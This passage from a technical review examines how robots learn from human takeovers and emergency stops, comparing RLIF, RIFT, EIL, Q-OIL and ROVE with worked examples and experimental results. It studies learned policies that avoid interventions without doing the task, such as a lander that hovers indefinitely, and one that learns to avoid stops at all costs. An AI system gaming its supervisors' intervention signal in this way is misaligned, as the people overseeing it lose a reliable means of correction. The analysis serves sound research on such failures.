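Pronovost and colleagues use a similar rule in some of their lander experiments. The program knows the optimal values and stops the craft when an action is worse than the best one by more than a threshold B, which they set to 5, 3 or 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the extra term in the bound is 500, 300 or 100. They count a landing as successful if the total reward is at least 200. That total isn't strictly comparable with the extra term, because the bound discounts later rewards, but even with the strictest supervisor the bound allows a policy that performs much worse than the best one.

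Suppose a landing from the current state is worth 200 and hovering for one step only delays it. Hovering then lowers that value by 200 − 0.99 × 200 = 2. A supervisor with B = 1 stops the craft when it hovers, but one with B = 3 or B = 5 lets it hover for ever, since no single step loses enough value to justify a stop.

The appendix to the RLIF paper compares the sets of policies that maximise the takeover reward at different tolerances, δ. The lemma states that the set shrinks as δ grows, but its proof shows that the set expands, as one would expect, since a more tolerant supervisor accepts more policies. Many of these extra policies may be bad at the task, but Luo and colleagues don't pursue this consequence. Their bound also assumes that the supervisor applies the same standard in every state. A supervisor who only watches for fast descents near the ground violates this assumption, so the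 bound doesn't rule out hovering.

### The shape of the set that takeovers leave

Pronovost and colleagues work out when avoiding takeovers is enough. They describe a policy by its state-action visitation, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(the robot is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0 and gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor steps in when the robot takes action a in state s. The policy's takeover rate, which they call the intervention functional, is then

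I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

This function is linear in d. If one policy has a takeover rate of 0.10 and another 0.02, tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose between them gives a rate of 0.06. If both have a rate of zero, so does every mixture. The possible visitations form a many-sided solid, and those with the lowest takeover rate form one of its flat sides, edges or corners, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face.

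In a simple example, a robot has one state and four actions. The supervisor always stops the first action and never stops the other three, which have true rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1 that the robot never sees. A policy here is four action probabilities that add up to 1, so the possible policies form a tetrahedron with one corner for each action. The policies that never provoke a stop form the triangular face opposite the first corner. They all produce the same record of stops, but their true rewards range from 0 to 1.

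Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by this range, the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. A smaller range means a more informative supervisor. Here the range is 1. If the supervisor also stopped the second action, only an edge of the tetrahedron would remain, and the range would be 0.8. If they stopped the third action as well, only the best corner would remain, and any policy the algorithm chose from it would be optimal.

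Real tasks have the same two extremes. If a supervisor interrupts every departure from the expert's action, only the expert's policy avoids takeovers, but if the supervisor objects to only one action in one state, almost every policy does. Luo and colleagues' informed supervisors were close to the first extreme, and the lander's supervisor is much closer to the second.

### How the penalty becomes a constraint

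RLIF's learning algorithm also rewards entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. In effect it minimises

I(d) − ω · (average entropy of the policy)

where ω sets the weight of the entropy. Pronovost and colleagues prove what happens as ω shrinks towards zero, provided that some policy can avoid takeovers altogether. The policy then uses only actions that still allow it to avoid every later takeover. Among these, it maximises entropy with a reward of zero.

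In this limit, the penalty of −1 therefore acts as a constraint that determines which actions remain available. A penalty of −10 would leave the same ones. Once the policy satisfies the constraint, the takeovers have no further influence on it. In the four-action example, the maximum-entropy policy chooses each of the three remaining actions a third of the time, which earns an average of (0 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.4.

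When there are several states, a policy trained with a reward of zero still favors those where many actions are acceptable, because the algorithm also counts the entropy of future steps. Suppose four actions are acceptable high up and two near the ground. Choosing evenly among them gives an entropy of ln 4 = 1.39 per step high up and ln 2 = 0.69 near the ground, so a policy with no other goal would stay high. Pronovost and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it follows from their result and may help explain why the lander avoided the ground instead of drifting at random.

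### Staying close to a prior policy

Since the takeovers can't choose among the remaining policies, something else has to. Pronovost and colleagues use a prior policy π₀, typically one cloned from demonstrations, which knows something about the task but still makes mistakes. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), maximises the discounted sum over all steps of

−φ(s, a) − ω · KL(π(·|s) ‖ π₀(·|s))

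The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state are from the prior's. As ω shrinks towards zero, RIFT has the same set of acceptable actions as RLIF, but inside that set it maximises entropy with a reward of ln π₀(a|s) instead of zero. Actions that are more probable under the prior therefore get a higher reward.

If the prior in the four-action example is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), RIFT removes the first action and rescales the other three to probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The true reward is then 0.2/3 + 1/2 = 0.567, compared with 0.4 for RLIF. If the prior is (0.4, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05), most of the remaining probability goes to the second action, which has no reward, and RIFT's true reward is only 0.1.

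The table adds the stricter supervisors.

| Actions the supervisor stops | Range of true reward on the face | RLIF | RIFT, good prior | RIFT, poor prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.1 |
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| First, second and third | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prior matters most when the supervisor is least informative. In the top row, RIFT beats its starting prior in both cases. If the stopped action earns nothing, the good prior earns 0.34 and the poor one 0.06, and RIFT multiplies each value by 1/0.6. But RIFT keeps the prior's ratios between the acceptable actions, so it can't learn that the fourth action is better than the second.

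Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if at least two visitations remain on the face, no choice among them is best under every true reward. The prior therefore adds information about the task, and RIFT is only as good as that information wherever the supervisor didn't intervene.

Another result guarantees that RIFT never has a higher takeover rate than its prior, whatever the value of ω. RLIF has no such guarantee. Suppose the prior takes the stopped action 5 per cent of the time and ω = 1. The entropy term pulls RLIF towards equal probabilities, so it takes that action 11 per cent of the time, while RIFT takes it 2 per cent of the time. RIFT's guarantee covers only takeovers, although the abstract calls it "provable improvement over the prior". If the supervisor sometimes interrupts good behaviour, RIFT can have fewer takeovers than its prior and still do worse at the task.

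A separate calculation in the appendix shows where a stop helps most. Slightly penalising an action in a state brings the robot closer to an expert if the robot takes that action there more often than the expert does. A hovering craft spends far more time in the air than an expert would, so stops for hovering would be very useful, but the lander's supervisor never makes them.

### What a stop does to the future

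The target value for a step that ends in an emergency stop turned out to be important. Pronovost and colleagues use −1 + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the state the robot would have continued from. Because the stop ends the run, it would also seem natural to use −1 alone, as if nothing followed it.

They tested the first version with the penalty set to zero, which should have left the prior policy unchanged. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. A stop ends the run, which removes the future reward the algorithm expects. This loss acted as a hidden penalty that outweighed the incentive to stay close to the prior policy. A designer who uses emergency stops can therefore make avoiding them the dominant goal without meaning to.

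### Testing RLIF and RIFT on other supervisors

The main experiments used the lander and two simulated walking or running robots. Pronovost and colleagues trained priors of varying quality by behavior cloning on an optimal policy's demonstrations, and they usually repeated each experiment five to ten times. They ran RLIF as RIFT with ω = 0 and only emergency stops. Luo and colleagues' version also trained on the supervisor's own actions and some demonstrations, so these results may understate RLIF's performance.

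RLIF did well when the threshold B was low and got worse as the supervisor became more tolerant. RIFT did better across thresholds and priors, and its lead was largest with tolerant supervisors and good priors, as the theory predicts. In Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, RLIF's robot bounced as it moved slowly forward, while RIFT's ran faster.

They also made the lander's supervisor slow or unreliable. The table gives a selection of the success rates:

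| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Stops 20 steps late | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Makes a needless stop in 80% of runs | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Makes a needless stop in 99% of runs | 0.59 | 0.61 |

Most of the RLIF figures have a margin of about 0.2 either way, so the smaller ups and downs may be chance. The collapse at 32 steps is not. With a delay, the penalty falls on a step that may have had nothing to do with the mistake. If the run ended during the delay, the program put the stop on the last step, which could have been the touchdown itself. Long delays may therefore have taught RLIF that reaching the ground was the mistake. (Human supervisors are late too, though not by a fixed number of steps.)

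Needless stops did RIFT more harm than missed ones, because every stop ends the run early and leaves what would have followed unobserved. Pronovost and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for RIFT over RLIF even at extreme levels of needless stopping. When 98 per cent of runs contained a needless stop, RIFT succeeded 78 per cent of the time and RLIF 43 per cent, but at 99 per cent the two were practically equal.

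It is less clear how much of RIFT's success came from the stops. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the steps that called for a stop, the average penalty for a bad step was a hundredth of its usual size, and RIFT still landed 95 per cent of the time. Either the prior made few mistakes, or a very weak signal was enough to correct them. A row for the prior alone would settle this, but the results for slow and unreliable supervisors don't include one.

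The prior also influenced the policy more than one would expect from ω = 0.001. The researchers replaced the prior's action distribution with a narrow normal distribution around its preferred action, because training was unstable otherwise. With this distribution, ω = 0.001 gives a penalty at every step of 0.2 times the squared distance from the prior's action. If the robot moves one control 0.5 away from the prior's action, on a scale from −1 to 1, the penalty is 0.05, so 20 such steps are penalized as much as one stop. The theorem about vanishing ω therefore describes these experiments only roughly, although results stayed close to the best when ω varied by a factor of 10 to 100.

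Pronovost and colleagues found more direct support for the theory when they deliberately used a prior with no information beyond what the supervisor had already provided. They trained this prior from scratch only to avoid stops. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT didn't meaningfully improve it.

The hovering came from supervisors that followed simple physical rules and stopped the craft only in particular regions. Separate RLIF training runs under the same rule ended in quite different behaviour, as one would expect if the rule leaves many policies equally good. RIFT usually landed. When it failed under a rule based on horizontal movement, it crashed, which that rule did nothing to prevent.

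The researchers then made the descent rule so strict that it would also have stopped the expert. RIFT's craft came down more slowly than in any demonstration, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed attempt. Neither the expert nor the prior had behaved like this. Stops can thus lead a robot to new ways of doing a task, as long as it already has some information about what the task is.

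### The hovering lander under EIL

The first part of EIL's objective, the share of time spent outside the good-enough region G, is an intervention functional with φ = 1 outside G and φ = 0 inside. It averages over a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, but it is linear in the same way, so every policy that stays inside G gets the same, best possible score. If the supervisor would leave a hovering craft alone, hovering is inside G, and a policy that only hovers gets that score too.

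Spencer and colleagues also include the corrections in the objective, while RLIF and RIFT do not. But a craft that always hovers never leaves G, so there are no corrections to match. Both parts of the objective are then zero, so hovering minimizes it. The guarantee for training on emergency stops alone doesn't exclude hovering either, since it ensures only a low bounds loss.

EIL's training data may still contain corrections from earlier rounds, when the craft was descending too fast. If the person fired the engine to slow the craft and then handed back control, the robot learns to brake from those corrections, and a robot that brakes everywhere will hover. If the person went on to land, the robot can learn how to land from low down, but not that the craft should come down in the first place, which it could learn from an ordinary demonstration of a whole landing.

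The implicit labels can make matters worse. EIL labels every step of a hovering run "good enough" and the fast descent before each takeover "bad". If the ground takes the place of the wall in the earlier worked example, these labels produce a score that rises as the craft gets lower. EIL treats low scores as good, so the craft climbs. Slow flight near the ground without a takeover would correct this, but only if the score also depends on speed and the craft has flown that way at least once.

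A real supervisor would probably lose patience and take over after a minute of hovering. EIL can't represent this reason well because G consists of state-action pairs, and the same pair would be acceptable for the first minute and unacceptable afterwards. The last stretch of hovering would be labeled bad and the rest good, and these contradictory labels would pull the score to the threshold. The contradiction would go away if the state included the time since the robot last made progress.

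EIL's driving experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because neither car could avoid takeovers by standing still. The model car's manoeuvres all moved it along the track, and the car in the video game had no brake. The model car also had a reference path to follow, which gave it information about the task, much as RIFT's prior does. A household robot that can stop moving has an easier way to avoid takeovers without doing its task.

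RIFT's remedy, a small penalty for departing from a policy cloned from demonstrations, would be easy to add to EIL. The penalty would select among the score functions that satisfy EIL's constraints. Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT only with RLIF, so they did not test whether corrections would make the penalty unnecessary.

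## How people intervene in practice

People who supervise robots often seem to take over because the robot is making no progress, not because of anything it has just done, as when a supervisor loses patience with a hovering lander. This casts doubt on two assumptions that Spencer and colleagues make about takeovers: that the robot's behaviour just before one was unacceptable, and that its behaviour was good enough whenever the person left it alone. Their experiments could hardly test these assumptions, because the supervisor was either a program or a single person trained to be consistent.

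### Measuring progress with a reference policy

The most direct test comes from *Q-OIL*, in which Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm. Each participant had experience operating robots remotely. They each watched the arm learn three pick-and-place and assembly tasks by reinforcement learning, and could take over at any time with a 3D mouse. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

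The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task, with a reward only for success, and used its value functions to judge what the people were reacting to. V*(s) estimates how close state s is to success, and Q*(s, a) estimates the same for taking action a in s and then acting well. If success earns 1 and the discount is 0.99, a state d steps from success has a value of 0.99ᵈ, which is 0.61 at 50 steps and 0.66 at 41.

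This let them compare two explanations for a takeover. One is that the robot's current action is bad, which they measured by dividing its Q* value by that of the reference policy's action. The other is that the robot has made little progress over the last k steps, which they measured as V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}).

The quality of the robot's current action was almost the same whether or not people took over. Recent progress differed more, and it was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. In the plotted runs, people took over after the value had levelled off or fallen.

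The measures themselves may explain part of this contrast. An action that wastes one step multiplies the value by only 0.99, so the first measure stays close to 1 for most mistakes, and small errors in the learned Q* could hide the difference. Nine wasted steps in a row are much easier to detect. The protocol may also have encouraged the result. According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress". If they had been told to do this, we would expect progress to predict their takeovers.

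### The progress-based rule

The researchers turned the finding into an intervention rule for simulated supervisors. At each step, the supervisor takes over with probability

- α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ
- β otherwise.

They searched for the values of k and δ that best predicted the human takeovers, and used the same values for all people and tasks. The result was k = 9 and δ = −0.158, with α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

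The negative threshold is odd for a rule about stalling, because a robot that makes no progress scores 0, which is above −0.158 and so doesn't trigger the rule. Only a robot that clearly loses ground triggers it. On the scale above, a robot 50 steps from success would have to end up about 80 steps away within nine steps, perhaps by dropping what it was carrying. The fitted rule is therefore better evidence that people react to setbacks than that they react to stalls.

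The table compares its predictions on held-out human data with those of two alternatives. The last two columns convert the published precision and recall into counts, given that about 84 of every 1,000 steps were interventions.

| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall | Steps flagged per 1,000 | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 84 | 7 |
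| Quality of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 331 | 38 |
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 290 | 51 |

Recent progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of the steps it flags are false alarms. The paper also calls the data used to tune the rule "held out", so it is unclear whether the tuning and test data were separate.

The researchers also tested whether the rule leads to the same conclusions about learning algorithms as human supervision does. Four people supervised six algorithms on two of the tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress-based rule produced the same ranking as the people (a rank correlation of 1.0), but the random supervisor and the one that judged single actions did not.

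A random ordering of six algorithms would match with a probability of 1 in 720, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But this is one ranking from four people and two tasks, and two of the six algorithms are versions of the researchers' own method. Data from a few more participants could easily reverse the order of two algorithms with similar scores.

The test shows that the choice of simulated supervisor matters. HG-DAgger looked better with a simulated supervisor that judged single actions than with people. Many results for other methods also come from simulated supervisors that judge single actions, including ones that follow MILE's probit model, so the methods' rankings may not hold with human users.

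### Stalled robots and misplaced blame

If people take over because the robot has been making poor progress, the takeover still indicates a fault, but the fault may be spread over a long stretch of behaviour in which no single action was clearly unacceptable. EIL needs an estimate of where that stretch began, and a fixed window will often put the start in the wrong place.

In *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, a humanoid robot had to put a slice of bread into a toaster. Operators mainly took over after it had tried and failed three to five times to insert the bread. Suppose it made four attempts of 50 steps each before the takeover. With α_L = 1/6, EIL would label the last 33 steps bad and the other 167 good enough, including all of the first three failed attempts. With the model car's window of 15 steps, it would label 185 good enough.

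The robot probably acted much the same way in each attempt, so similar state-action pairs would get both labels. EIL's penalties then pull the scores of these pairs to the threshold, and the robot learns little about whether to keep pushing the bread against the toaster.

People can delay an intervention deliberately. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded runs and could intervene once in each, by giving the robot a new point to drive to. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds while the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself after that long. The participant thought intervening might be unnecessary, even though they didn't find the robot's behaviour acceptable while it was stuck.

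The 11 novices intervened earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to recover. The same recording would therefore get different "good enough" labels depending on who was watching. The statistical evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.006 suggests, because the test appears to treat each person's four responses as independent.

A longer window would mislabel ordinary behaviour in other runs, so it would be better to start the window where progress stopped. But *Q-OIL* measured progress with value functions trained on a success reward, which EIL is designed to do without. A designer who has such a reward could also train the robot on it directly.

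### How long people take to react

People need time to take over, even when they want to act at once. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed trials of self-driving cars in California and found that test drivers took control an average of 0.83 seconds after the automation disengaged. People are usually slower when they have to notice a fault themselves. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, cite laboratory studies in which drivers responded to obvious steering failures in about one to two seconds without an alert.

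Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, tested 32 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself but drifted into the oncoming lane on a bend. The drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to respond by steering, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel, and none kept the car in its lane.

For a robot that acts ten times a second, these reactions last 12 to 17 steps. A ten-step window would leave the first two to seven bad steps labelled good enough. This is hard to fix because the delay depends on the fault. In their own simulator experiment, Mole and colleagues made a car drift off a bend at different rates. When the drift was slower, drivers took longer to respond and their response times varied more. A window that suits a sudden swerve is therefore too short for a gradual drift, where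 an early correction would be most useful.

In 2.5 per cent of the trials, drivers took over before the failure began. EIL would label good driving as bad in these cases. Drivers took over before the end in only 85.6 per cent of the trials that Mole and colleagues analysed. Not all of the remaining trials were missed failures, because each trial lasted 15 seconds and the mildest faults left plenty of time to respond after the trial ended.

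All these drivers knew they were supposed to supervise a car. Someone who supervises a slow household robot for an hour may well be less alert, though waiting to intervene is usually less risky.

### When silence isn't approval

A person may leave bad behaviour alone because they don't recognise it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tunnel scenarios, the robot chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected it. An inefficient route is harder to spot than a robot stuck against a wall because it looks like normal operation. EIL would label this choice good enough in most participants' data, and more runs with the same people would mostly repeat the error.

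People may also notice a fault and not know how to stop it. In a second scenario from Paula and colleagues, the car braked for no reason, and the driver could cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 drivers, 25 failed to do so, although 16 had received the kind of information found in a car's manual. A log of who was in control would show no successful takeover for those 25, even though they were not content with the braking.

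Supervisors can also be inattentive. A reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' 2020 paper pointed out that nobody can watch a robot constantly, and that one or two seconds can decide whether a car crashes. Paula and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers paid less attention once they trusted a partly automated car. One long-term study found that drivers took their hands off the wheel more as they got used to the system.

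When the person isn't always watching, a lack of intervention is weaker evidence that the robot is behaving well. Suppose the person watches a share w of the time and, while watching, interrupts every bad step and no good ones. Good steps are then always left alone, and bad steps are left alone with probability 1 − w. If w = 0.9, a good step is ten times as likely as a bad one to be left alone. If w falls to 0.5, it is only twice as likely.

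EIL gives both steps the same label with the same weight. As the robot improves, the person takes over less often and trusts it more, so the good-enough set increasingly consists of labels from the period when the person is paying least attention. A robot could record where the person is looking and leave out steps that happen while they look away, but none of the methods covered so far does this.

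### Standards that move in both directions

The same reviewer objected that the good-enough region G changes during training. A supervisor may accept behaviour from a beginner that they would reject later, and may accept a risky manoeuvre from a robot that can carry it out well. If standards rise, the oldest "good enough" labels are the most misleading.

If supervisors become more tolerant, the newest labels are the most misleading. The supervisor did become more tolerant in the traffic experiments by Zhu and colleagues, but the researchers caused this by raising the supervisor's target level during training, so it isn't evidence that people behave this way.

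It is unclear whether people's standards more often rise or fall. The experienced participants in the tunnel study waited longer to step in, which fits growing tolerance. But in the earlier work that Wang and colleagues describe, people stepped in sooner when a robot seemed more competent. Discarding old data helps if standards rise but makes the problem worse if they fall, so a designer can't rely on that alone.

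One way round this is to ask the supervisor, as Zhu and colleagues did with their grades for late takeovers. On their four-point scale, the lowest grade meant a minor mistake such as a slight slowdown, and the highest meant that the car had already crashed or that the supervisor could no longer prevent the run from ending. Replacing these grades with the target levels reduced the distance the car covered on the highway from 928 to 706. This suggests that the supervisor's actual tolerance often differed from the target. It also means that the timing of a takeover was more useful when the supervisor gave explicit feedback about it.

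### Corrections that contain mistakes

*Q-OIL* also roughly measures the quality of the corrections people make during takeovers. It estimates how many steps from success the robot would be after the person's action and after the best action, then divides the first number by the second. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. The average was 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations and 3.16 for actions during takeovers. The difference makes sense, since a person who takes over has to start from a bad position that the robot got into.

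They also scored the progress of each takeover as a whole. If the person controls the robot for 15 steps and brings it from 60 steps away from success to 54, the score is 6/15 = 0.4. A score of 1 means progress as fast as the reference policy's. In 83.0 per cent of takeovers the score was below 1, and in 30.1 per cent it was negative, meaning the robot ended up further from success than when the person stepped in.

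The person's action scored higher than the robot's under the same reference Q* in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. By this measure, EIL's ranking constraint and the preference pairs in later methods favour the wrong action in about 30 to 48 per cent of cases.

These scores probably make people look worse than they were. Q* assumes that the robot acts well after the action being scored, so a single poor action should usually add only a few steps, and an average ratio of 3.16 is surprisingly high. Steps close to success may explain some of this, because a delay of two steps there can triple the time remaining. But the reference value functions may also be unreliable for actions that the reference policy would never take. People often used a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot ended up grasping it from the right. Both can work,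 and a value function trained mostly on one may undervalue the other.

Copying a person's corrections is a problem when the person and the robot use different strategies, even if the corrections are good. A robot that already grasps from the right gains little from scattered examples of grasping from the left, and if it copies them strictly, it may switch between the two. This problem differs from the one in the CarRacing game, where an erratic expert limited learning, because each person may be consistent and still use a different strategy from the robot's.

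On a humanoid, training on human corrections can make the policy worse. In *ROVE*, an operator wearing motion-capture equipment has to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then spend some time hesitating, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position, a period called the adaptation stage. HG-DAgger, which copied these movements along with the useful ones, did worse on both tasks than the policy it started from, and the robot became hesitant.

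ROVE therefore supports using a positive α_E in EIL when the robot is hard to control. Leaving the first α_E of the takeover out of the ranking constraint as well would be safer, because otherwise the robot would still learn to prefer the operator's hesitant movements.

ROVE penalises the robot for needing a takeover and places that penalty at the end of the adaptation stage. Moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success at wiping a whiteboard from 65 to 50 per cent, but that is only three trials out of 20, so the exact position may not matter much. The results for the whole method are more convincing. ROVE trains a value function on all the data and favours the actions that most improve the estimated value. Over three rounds, it raised success from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster.

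*Q-OIL* also avoids relying on strict copying. It trains the robot by reinforcement learning on the task reward, with a small bonus for every step under human control and a small weight on copying, so the robot tries actions similar to the person's. A separate value function estimates future reward without the bonus, so the bonus isn't credited to the mistakes that led to the takeover.

In simulations with programmed corrections, HG-DAgger was competitive when the corrections came from a perfect policy but fell behind Q-OIL as their quality dropped. With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and HG-DAgger only partly learned the tasks. RLIF, which penalises the step before each takeover, failed to learn them within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. However, Q-OIL also learned from a task reward, which HG-DAgger and RLIF do not use, so its lead can't be attributed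 solely to better use of the takeovers.
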